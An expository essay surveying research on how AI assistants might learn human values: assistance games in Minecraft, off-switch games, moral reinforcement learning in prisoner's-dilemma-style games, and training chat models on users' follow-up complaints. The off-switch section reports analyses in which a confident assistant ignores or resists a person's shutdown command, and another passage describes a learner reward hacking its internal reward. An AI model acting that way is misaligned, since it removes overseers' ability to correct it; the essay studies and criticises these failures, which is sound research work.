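None of this establishes that interaction beats preference labels, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run a full RLHF baseline. They explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater could hardly say whether a step left is more useful than a step up. That is a good reason not to label single steps, but raters could have compared recordings of whole building sessions. The imitation-trained assistant is also a weak substitute for RLHF because it had only nine sessions of expert help to copy. The *AssistanceZero* assistant practised in simulation, where it learned from the score and the true blueprint, so some of the gap between the two may come from practice.

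The goal was also a house rather than a moral value. Every block counted for one point, so the assistant had no trade-offs to learn and no need to understand why someone might want a low wall. It did learn a narrow kind of practical judgement about when it had enough information to help and when it should hold back. An assistant for Ines would need that too, but it would have to recognise far subtler signs than a broken block.

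The developers also fixed the space of goals beforehand. It contains more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, and the test houses were new to the assistant, but every goal is an arrangement of ten types of block. Suppose a father is building with his daughter and wants her to put on the roof. An assistant that finishes the roof for them would get full points but prevent what the father wanted. More evidence wouldn't help, because the father's real goal isn't among the candidates, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

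Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for chat models in which θ would be a written description of what the user wants. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The researchers expect such an assistant to ask more questions and to have less reason to deceive people to win approval. A description could include the father's wish, but the developers would still have to think of wishes like his when they assembled the descriptions. The judging model would also do much the same job as a reward model.

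### Mistaking the builder

The belief of 0.92 in the lower wall is reliable only if the two probabilities that produced it are accurate. Suppose this builder often removes a top block to replace it with a different material, and so breaks one with probability 0.6 whichever height is intended. The assistant's belief should then stay at 0.5, because the broken block carries no information about the height. An assistant with the original human model would still reach 0.92 and start taking down the wall, even when it was already the right height.

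Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight human models to find out which kind makes a good assistant. Two assumed that people pursue their reward almost optimally, one of them roughly following the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The builders they simulated finished about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people had finished 42 per cent. Three models imitated recordings of real builders. They predicted the next action well, but small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes the best of them had built 41 per cent of the house, compared with 80 per cent for people. The last three combined imitation with planning and built at close to human speed.

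The two near-optimal models produced the worst assistants, and the three that combined imitation with planning produced the best. This is probably because an assistant trained with a near-perfect builder treats a carelessly placed block as part of the design. The better models used recordings of only five people over 18 sessions, which was apparently enough for building houses. Moral choices vary far more than building habits, and nobody has comparable recordings of people putting off a hard conversation.

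A human model can also be wrong about whether people are trying to communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a person and a robot building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third, and then the robot adds the fourth. The shape is either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or another shape that needs both at the side.

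Suppose the robot is 75 per cent sure of the L, but the person wants the other shape and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone building an L could start with either block, so a block at the side has a probability of only one half if the goal is the L, but it is certain if the goal is the other shape. The robot's belief in the other shape rises to

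0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4,

which isn't enough, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the L. If the person had started with the top instead, the robot would have completed the L too. Whenever the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of the L, the person has no way to correct it.

The solution is for the robot to treat the move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted the L and knew that the robot was watching would put a block on top, because only the L needs one there. If the person puts a block at the side instead, the robot becomes certain after one move that they want the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this approach gives the best possible result in games where each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. Few moral situations meet those conditions. Ines could signal that she values candour by speaking to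 Tom, but she might lose the friendship.

Their result also depends on people using the signals. Someone who wants an L and absent-mindedly starts at the side will now get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot becomes more responsive to what people do, even if its model of people is inaccurate. That gives more control to a builder who knows the convention, but less to one who doesn't. They checked the method by calculation, not with human builders, so they have no evidence of how many people would use the signals.

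### When the assistant stops asking

The value of a question about the wall fell from five points to 0.7 as the assistant became surer of the answer. The same reasoning applies to letting people switch a machine off. In the model of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait to see whether the person stops it. Let U be the plan's value to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. If the person stops every bad plan and no good one, waiting is worth

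E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0),

the value of the better of the other two options. The robot does best to leave its off switch alone, because the person's decision tells it whether the plan is good.

Suppose a plan will either gain or lose the person 10 points. The table compares acting at once with waiting for the person's answer, both when the person is never wrong and when they are wrong 5 per cent of the time.

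| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for someone who is always right | Wait for someone who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 90 per cent, the robot should wait for either person, but at 99 per cent it does better to ignore the one who sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think ignoring a person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

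Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the assistant has learned all it can about people's goals, it has no further reason to let them correct it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People could help it by saying which colour they like, but nothing they say about colours will stop it from making paperclips, because it is uncertain only about the colour.

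An assistant that really knows what someone wants can arguably help them by confidently overruling their occasional slips. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accept that this may be fine if the AI has learned a person's preferences perfectly, but they worry about an assistant that is confident and wrong. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) For example, an assistant convinced that you love vanilla ice cream may not believe you when you ask for chocolate, and may conclude that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the assumed reward function removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

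The reply therefore works only if the assistant's goal space and model of the human are correct, and developers want an off switch mainly because they can't be sure of either. The standard game also assumes that θ never changes, so a confident assistant could easily mistake Ines's change of mind for an error.

Uncertainty is still useful, but an assistant shouldn't rely on it alone to stay open to correction. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands even when more of their assumptions fail. Requiring permission for everything would go too far, though. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, which would make it safe but practically useless. They also found it somewhat reassuring that when an agent in their simple models stayed on after being told to shut down, it typically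 paused or asked about another plan, and was unlikely to go ahead with the one the person had just rejected.

### What learning can guarantee

The Minecraft results come from one game, so they leave open how well an assistant could learn in general. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, supply the first efficient learning methods that come with a guarantee. In their version, a person and an assistant play many short rounds. In each round, the person has some preference and takes an action, the assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds, and both receive the same reward. The measure of failure is assistance regret,

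α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned),

where the best pair is the one that someone would choose with hindsight, and α is the share of its reward that the players aim for.

They prove that the two players can reach a share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, and that the average shortfall from this target shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as the square root of T if the players agree on a code beforehand. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

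The hard part is deciding what each signal should mean. Suppose a person has four buttons and hundreds of possible wishes, and the assistant must choose one response per button. The person and the assistant need the four responses that together satisfy as many wishes as possible, and there are too many combinations to try. The limit applies to the hardest games, so it doesn't mean that an assistant will fail 37 per cent of the time in ordinary use. The *AssistanceZero* assistant helped people build houses without such a guarantee.

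The guarantee also assumes that the person follows a particular learning algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which most real assistants would not. If the assistant could observe how good its advice to Ines had been, most of the problem of learning her values would already be solved. In practice, someone would have to score the advice, and the simplest way would be to ask Ines to rate it, which would be a preference label.

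The theorem holds when preferences change from round to round, provided their order doesn't depend on how the players act. Suppose there are three possible wishes and two signals, and the players earn a point whenever the assistant grants the current wish. In hindsight, they could always have earned a point in at least two-thirds of the rounds by using the signals for the two most common wishes. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an opponent who chooses each wish after studying the play so far can hold them to a point in half the rounds on average, however long they play. Real people don't change their wishes to defeat an assistant, so an assistant may still do well with someone whose preferences respond to its advice. Six weeks of advice may be part of what changed Ines's view of silence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an assistant will do well with her.

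## Moral conduct learned by trial and error in games

The Minecraft assistant improved through practice, but it practised only building. Researchers have also let systems practise moral choices, usually in simple games where an agent can gain by making another player worse off. The agent's reward depends on its own actions and those of the other players, so training requires no preference labels or recordings of people.

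The best-known game of this kind is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used these payoffs, with the agent's points first in each pair:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

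Whatever the other player does, defecting earns the agent one more point in that round. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

### One round with a penalty

Tennant and colleagues gave the agent a moral reward as well as, or instead of, its points. One version is based on duty (deontological ethics) and subtracts 3 points when the agent defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round. The other is utilitarian and gives the agent the total of both players' points.

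Suppose the other player has just cooperated, and the agent's reward is its points minus the penalty of 3 for defecting. If the other player cooperates again, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 4 − 3 = 1 for defecting. If the other player now defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 − 3 = −2 for defecting. Cooperating is better by two points either way. Any penalty above 1 would make cooperating better, because defecting gains the agent only one point before the penalty. If the other player defected last time, there is no penalty, so the agent does better by defecting in return.

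The utilitarian reward leads to different conduct. The players' total is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always adds 2. A utilitarian agent will therefore keep cooperating with someone who defects in every round, scoring 0 each time while the other player scores 4. Many people would call that foolish rather than good, but it maximizes the agent's reward.

Cooperation is weak evidence of either kind of morality, because a selfish agent may also cooperate if it is patient. Suppose its opponent plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, cooperating forever is worth 3 / (1 − γ) and defecting forever is worth 4 + γ / (1 − γ), so cooperating is worth more whenever γ is above one third. The selfish agent would stop cooperating once it met someone who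 couldn't retaliate.

### A small language model learns to cooperate

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google. The model read a description of the game and the previous moves, then replied with one of two neutral labels, so it couldn't just pick the nicer-sounding word. Its opponent was either tit-for-tat or a second language model learning at the same time.

The model learned to defect when it was trained on its own points. It learned to cooperate with the moral rewards, and it largely stopped defecting against cooperators under the penalty. A model first trained to be selfish and then switched to a moral reward unlearned much of its selfish play. This is useful for repairing an agent that has picked up bad habits, but it is also slightly worrying, because nothing in the method suggests that a moral agent couldn't be retrained to be selfish in the same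 way.

Some of the learned strategies carried over to four other games, including the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but either can settle for a hare alone. Like the first game, these have two players, two actions and a table of points. An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that the games are too alike to establish that the model had learned a moral principle. The objection is fair, because a model that had only learned to prefer the action with the higher joint score would pass the same test. The order of words in the prompt also affected some of the trained models' choices.

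*Pedagogical Games* (2026) provides better evidence of transfer. It trained a language model only on numerical games containing no moral language, and the model then took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction occurred only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Two-player reciprocity games, the type Tennant and colleagues had used, did not have this effect. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

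Practice without a moral reward can make agents do worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had agents play a series of increasingly complex games, and the agents' payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4 per cent. Agents that have mostly played games where defection is rewarded may come to expect everyone to defect. In a four-player Stag Hunt, letting agents send each other a single word raised cooperation from zero to 48.3 per cent, so some failures to cooperate come from not knowing what the others will do rather than from selfishness.

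### When the caregiver leaves

In these games, agents receive the moral reward throughout training. Children, by contrast, often go on behaving as they were taught even when their parents are absent. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a simple model of how that could happen.

Their learner moves around a five-by-five grid with a green square and three obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward and none for turning. At first, a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square, so a four-step trip there earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 points. After the caregiver has gone, the same trip loses 0.18 points, so an ordinary learner does best to stay where it is. In the experiment, the ordinary learner soon stopped reaching the square.

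Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner a second neural network, which they trained on the caregiver's past rewards to predict how much the caregiver would give for any action in any situation. The learner's total reward was

U = Rₑ + P · Rₛ + (1 − P) · Rᵢ,

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment (here just the cost of moving), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

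The learner could also teach itself new tasks. After learning with one obstacle in the grid, it had to cope with five, without the caregiver there to say when it had succeeded. By practising with its internal reward, it did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's rewards. This is probably because the second network only has to recognise a good result, while the policy has to find a whole route.

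With only one twelfth of the caregiver's lessons, the learner collected more and more internal reward while reaching fewer green squares, because it had learned to go round in loops. Suppose, for example, that the internal reward wrongly gives 0.1 points for turning on the spot in one corner. Turning for all 20 steps of an episode would earn 2 points, more than the 1.6 for reaching four green squares. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a faulty measure of what its designers wanted. More lessons made the predictions more accurate, and each doubling of the number of rewards the caregiver gave cut their squared error about tenfold.

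Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that the caregiver leave once another lesson would improve the internal reward by less than the lesson costs. They admit that a learner can estimate this improvement only poorly, because it lacks information about the situations it will face.

One of their experiments comes closer to morality. A boulder blocked another player's way to the green square, and only the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player reached the square. After the caregiver left, the learner kept clearing the path in new grids, although the environment gave it no reward for this.

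A parent might more naturally praise a child when the boulder moves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal, and would presumably keep moving them when nobody needed to get past. To avoid this mistake, the learner would have to work out why the caregiver approves, which it cannot do. It therefore learned whom to help in these grids without learning a reason to help.

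The study also makes interaction and labels harder to distinguish. To approve of an act is to judge it good, so approval is a preference label given on the spot. The internal reward is then a reward model, a resemblance that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note. InstructGPT's last stage of training, which used no raters, is structured much like the period after the caregiver leaves.

### Practising an ethical theory

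An agent can play these games well without being able to explain why betrayal is wrong. An and Du tried to train the reasoning along with the choice. They started with 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then worked through each dilemma as a utilitarian, as someone guided by duty, and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what kind of person to be. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three approaches favoured different actions, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

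They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, one for each theory. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the action Claude had chosen under the same theory, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its answer was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2 points. Choosing the other action could therefore earn at most 1 point in total, so a model always scored higher by matching Claude's choice than by talking like a utilitarian and choosing otherwise. But it could still earn extra points for vocabulary that played no part in its decision.

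| Theory | Score before training | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Duty-based | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The 0.964 score compares the model's agreement with each of the three theories, using a formula that can exaggerate the differences, so it does not mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96 per cent of the time. With one plausible setting of the formula, a model that chose the utilitarian action in 70 per cent of cases, and each rival theory's action in 30 per cent, would score about 0.96. The duty-based model also got worse after the middle of its training.

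The model's virtue ethics score never rose above its starting value. An and Du suggest that the untrained model already leaned toward virtue ethics, leaving little for the reward to add. But the starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement, and training lowered it. A more basic problem may be that a choice between two actions captures little of what virtue ethics is about. For Aristotle, virtue comes from long practice, and a single answer reveals little about character. With results from only one small model, it is hard to know which explanation is right.

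The other two theories were also simplified. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and the answer recorded as utilitarian is to kill him. A utilitarian could object that everyone is safer in wars where soldiers spare the wounded. The trained model couldn't discover this, because each dilemma ended when it answered. Its trial and error consisted only of checking its choices against Claude's.

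### When doing right costs something

Games might still give a model practice that it does not get from reading about ethics, in keeping to a value when doing so lowers its payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) examined how nine language models behaved in that situation without special training.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game. In the public goods game, players pay into a pot that grows by a fixed factor before they share it equally. If the factor is 1.5, each unit paid in returns 0.75 to each player, so the payer loses 0.25 and the other player gains 0.75. Backmann and colleagues set these games in stories that raise moral issues. In one, the model runs a technology company that can win 75 per cent of new users by violating people's privacy if its rival does not. In another, two business partners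 have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully.

| Model | Cooperation in the plain game | Cooperation with a moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The moral story made every model more cooperative, but none cooperated consistently. All nine cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early. Most kept the contract more reliably than they protected privacy, although violating privacy hurts people who have no part in the game. Backmann and colleagues think this may be because the contract was with a partner, while the companies in the privacy story were competitors.

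These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The measure is also debatable because it counts cooperation as moral even with a partner who cheats every month, when it might be quite fair to stop sharing earnings with them. The prompts gave the models no explicit goals, so some may have responded as if the task were to play a ruthless chief executive. Still, the results bring to mind Dishaw's hedge fund manager, who can explain why an act is wrong and does it anyway.

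### Where the values come from

In all the training described here, someone supplied the values before the learner started. Tennant and colleagues chose the penalty, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner programmed the caregiver, and An and Du took their answers from Claude. If Tennant and colleagues had given a bonus of 3 points for betraying a cooperator, the same algorithm would have taught the learner to do so. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (2023), they describe the values as "interchangeable" and leave the choice to whoever uses the system.

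The designer also decides whose interests count. Suppose the two players in a game are shops that agree to keep their prices high. Each "cooperates" by not undercutting the other, and their combined profit is largest when both keep the agreement. A utilitarian reward that adds up only the two shops' profits would train them to overcharge their customers. More play would not correct this, because the reward leaves out the customers' losses.

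Trial and error may not be necessary to produce such conduct. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) made a selfish and a moral version of GPT-4o by training it on worked answers calculated from a formula, rather than having it learn by playing. The moral version was modelled on *homo moralis*, an agent from economics that gives some weight to the payoff it would get if everybody acted as it does. With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs, such an agent would cooperate if that weight were above one third.

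Tennant and colleagues think supplying the principles is a strength. They place methods on a scale from fixed rules to pure learning, with RLHF and IRL at the learning end. Rules are easy to inspect, but nobody can write one for every situation, and two rules may conflict. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot caught between two of its laws stands still while its human colleagues are in danger. Pure learning handles new situations better and can pick up preferences that people find hard to state, but it offers few guarantees, and selfish learners in social dilemmas often learn to defect. Tennant and colleagues therefore recommend stating the principle as a reward and letting the agent learn from experience how to act on it.

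Stating the reward explicitly makes the intended value visible, which a large set of preference labels does not. A regulator could read the penalty for betrayal and object to it. But a one-line reward is crude and can't adapt to different users. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025), Tennant and colleagues propose combining stated rewards with reward models learned from people. That seems sensible, though somebody would still have to decide which takes priority when a user's preferences conflict with the stated principle.

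In some experiments that Tennant and colleagues mention, agents come close to learning values from experience without a moral reward. If players can choose their partners, for instance, a defector may find that nobody wants to play with it, and learn to cooperate for the sake of its own points. Experience produces the good conduct, although the designer chose the rule that rewarded it. The agent has learned something closer to prudence than to fairness, since it would have no reason to treat other players well if they couldn't leave.

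Holding machines to a standard that people don't meet would be unfair. Children also get many of their values from others, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner argue that this is efficient, because no one can plan far enough ahead to work out from scratch which goals are worth having. A child can instead adopt goals that earlier generations have tried. On this account, consequences shape values over many lifetimes, as some ways of living last and others die out. But a value can last without being right, as the long traditions of blood feud show.

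People can also revise what their caregivers taught them, as Ines did when she stopped believing that silence about Tom's novel was kind. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner can't do this, because its internal reward stays fixed once the caregiver has left. In Ines's place, when Tom didn't call for ten days, it could have learned to break the news more gently, but not to value candour more than its caregiver had taught it to.

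## Chat models trained on users' own conversations

A chat model can keep getting guidance because its users react to its answers for as long as they use it, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner got none after its caregiver left. Users complain, for example, that an essay is too short or that an answer missed the point. Developers have mostly discarded these messages, but two recent methods train on them. One turns a complaint into a preference pair, which is a better and a worse answer to the same request. The other uses the complaint to identify which words of the answer were at fault.

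### What people write next

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages and found that 26.5 per cent retried an earlier request with some feedback, such as "make them creative". After the fifth turn, the share was 83 per cent. Only 1.25 per cent of messages expressed praise, since satisfied users often leave without comment.

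A complaint like this comes from the person who needed the answer and, unlike a rater's click, often identifies what was wrong with it. But it is harder to interpret than a click. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations. GPT-4o-mini then found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none.

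The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found that users tend to praise a model for answering something it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every response that earned thanks or a thumbs-up would therefore teach the model to comply with such requests.

### From a complaint to a preference pair

Jin and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. Suppose Ines asks for a message to Tom and gets a long draft that opens with the faults in his prose. She writes back, "Leave out the prose. Just ask him not to resign yet." The method then works as follows:

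1. A language model classifies her reply as feedback on the same request.
2. The model in training revises its draft in the light of the reply. Its instructions are to keep to safety and ethical guidelines whatever the user suggests, and not to make the answer much longer unless the user asks.
3. The revised draft becomes the preferred answer and the first draft the rejected one.
4. A model reads Ines's past messages and lists up to five points about how she likes an assistant to respond. This list is her persona.
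5. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, given the conversation and the persona.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of an answer y by how much more probable training has made it:

r(y) = β · log(π(y | x, p) / π₀(y | x, p)),

where x is the conversation, p is the persona, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and β sets the scale. These rewards go into the same Bradley-Terry formula that InstructGPT's reward model used. If β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the revised draft and halved that of the first, the gap in reward is ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39. The formula then gives the revised draft an 80 per cent chance of winning, and further training pushes this towards 100.

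For many requests, the user never replies to the model's answer. In these cases, the model writes 64 answers, a reward model given the persona scores them, and the best and worst become the pair. The only information about the user comes from the request and the persona.

The persona serves the same purpose as the numerical description of each user in Poddar and colleagues' method, but it is written in words a person can read.

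To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues also replaced its answers in the logs with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model they were training. Users' complaints therefore follow answers they never read, which weakens the connection to real users. One person who had asked for a 2,000-word essay wrote "i said 2000 + word", which is useful feedback on a short essay but would make no sense if Llama's replacement was already long enough.

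### How much the users contributed

To test the method on 100 users, Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether a new answer or ChatGPT's original answer better suited each user's persona. The trained models in the table all had the persona in their prompt.

| Model | Wins against ChatGPT's answer on personalisation |
|---|---|
| Llama before training, without the persona | 38.2% |
| Trained on answers rewritten without the complaint | 54.6% |
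| Trained on answers rewritten using the complaint | 62.5% |
| Trained on the best and worst of many answers, scored without the persona | 54.2% |
| Trained on the best and worst of many answers, scored with the persona | 62.3% |

Training on complaints raised the win rate by 24.3 points. But about two-thirds of that gain appeared when the model rewrote its answers without seeing the complaint, so the content of the complaints accounts for only about eight points. Giving the untrained model the persona added less than two points, which suggests that a model has to learn to use one.

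The personas used for judging and training came from the same kind of summary, so the test partly measured how well a model had learned to match such summaries. In a small human study, ten participants each judged 50 exchanges and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of the time. Like the usual raters, these participants were judging on behalf of other people, in this case the WildChat users.

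Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar idea. They trained two models on answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten with or without the user's complaint. Including the complaint improved results in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but worsened them in all four on a benchmark of longer, more detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model trained to infer unstated wishes gives less weight to what users explicitly ask for.

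### What the filter removes

Jin and colleagues found that most of the benefit disappeared when they stopped filtering the rewritten answers. On the tests based on real users, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

The main filter discards a pair if a reward model scores the rewrite below the original. Other rules discard pairs whose original answer was short or poor, and pairs whose rewrite scored far above the original, because a large gap often comes from an ambiguous request. Such a gap may also come from a bad answer that one remark corrected.

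Some filtering is necessary because users ask for harmful things, contradict themselves and try to trick the model, and a system that learned from every complaint would learn from that behaviour too. But Jin and colleagues also count as noise any signals "misaligned with common expectations", which could include signals that reflect a local norm. Suppose Ines tells the model to make her message blunter because of her pact with Tom. A reward model fitted to strangers' judgements may score the gentler draft higher, in which case the filter discards her correction. The reward model also receives her persona, which might mention that she likes bluntness, but it may not give that enough weight.

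The filter therefore makes training depend on preference labels again. The complaints come from users, but the filter uses a model of other people's judgements to keep or discard them. Someone could check how serious this is by reading a sample of the discarded pairs and separating the harmful requests from the merely unusual ones. If most were harmful, the filter would be working as intended.

An earlier round of cleaning also removes conversations of more than ten turns and users with more than a hundred conversations, who are often bots. These rules are reasonable for a noisy dataset, but they exclude some of the longest records of a person's use of the system. They could exclude Ines, for example, who could easily pass a hundred conversations in six weeks.

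### Which words were at fault

The second method doesn't use pairs, personas or reward models. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

The researchers put the objection into the prompt, as a future message that should guide the answer, and check how probable the model now finds each token of what it wrote. They compare this with the token's probability before the objection:

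Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁),

where yᵢ is the token, x is the conversation so far and o is the user's reply. Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.80, and then gave the comma after it 0.60. With the objection in view, "YES" rises to 0.96 and the comma falls to 0.03. The scores are ln(0.96 / 0.80) ≈ 0.18 and ln(0.03 / 0.60) ≈ −3.0. Training makes "YES" a little more probable and the comma much less so, and the next time someone asks for one word the model is likelier to stop there.

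This is called self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself. It gives more precise feedback than a preference label, which marks the whole answer as worse. It can also filter out irrelevant replies from the user. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, the scores for the email were close to zero because the multiplication was unrelated to it.

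Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The table shows their scores before and after training.

| Model | General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
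| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most gains are modest. The only decline of more than a tenth of a point was in maths and coding for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can already make good use of a user's reply. If the model misunderstands a complaint, training will reinforce the misunderstanding.

The 14,000 conversations came from a curated set of those in which users had given feedback, about 3 per cent of WildChat. When trained on a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B still improved on the first two tests, but by less, and lost 0.6 points in maths and coding. The method therefore depends less on filtering than the first one does. The curators also selected conversations for containing feedback, whether or not a reward model agreed with it, so this filter is less likely to remove unusual values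 or bad ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply.

### Does it optimise the user's hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that their method should work because it implicitly maximises the reward that the user has in mind but never states. Their argument rests on two assumptions, which they acknowledge are idealised.

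One is about the user, who chooses a reply o to the answer y with probability proportional to

p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)).

This is how likely the reply was anyway, multiplied by a term that grows with the reward r the user gets from an exchange that includes it. It closely resembles the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, with possible replies as the options. The other assumption is that a model that has seen the reply reweighs its possible answers exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The average score of a whole answer is then

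r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the user's average reward from the answer, and Z(x, y) is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the replies that were likely anyway.

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the second term as a normalisation, but it depends on the answer, so it can't be ignored when comparing answers. Suppose that, whatever Ines writes back, one piece of advice leaves her 5 units better off and another leaves her 5 units worse off. The first scores 5 − 5 = 0 and the second scores −5 − (−5) = 0, so both get the same score even if both assumptions hold. The formula gives high scores to answers that strongly affect what the user writes next, and good advice may not do that.

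Real users also break the first assumption. Ines dreads confrontation, so she may thank the model warmly if it tells her to say nothing to Tom. Training would then make the model more likely to give that advice. The benchmark results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is, but they don't cover cases like hers.

### Style, and what else a conversation contains

Both methods mostly learned how individual users like answers to look and sound. Jin and colleagues examined the personas of 5,000 users on four dimensions. About 60 per cent preferred expert-level answers, while 24 per cent preferred answers for beginners. Half wanted full answers, and 36 per cent wanted concise ones. Large majorities liked a serious tone and a clear structure. None of these preferences is a moral value, though a preference for simple language may sometimes reflect one.

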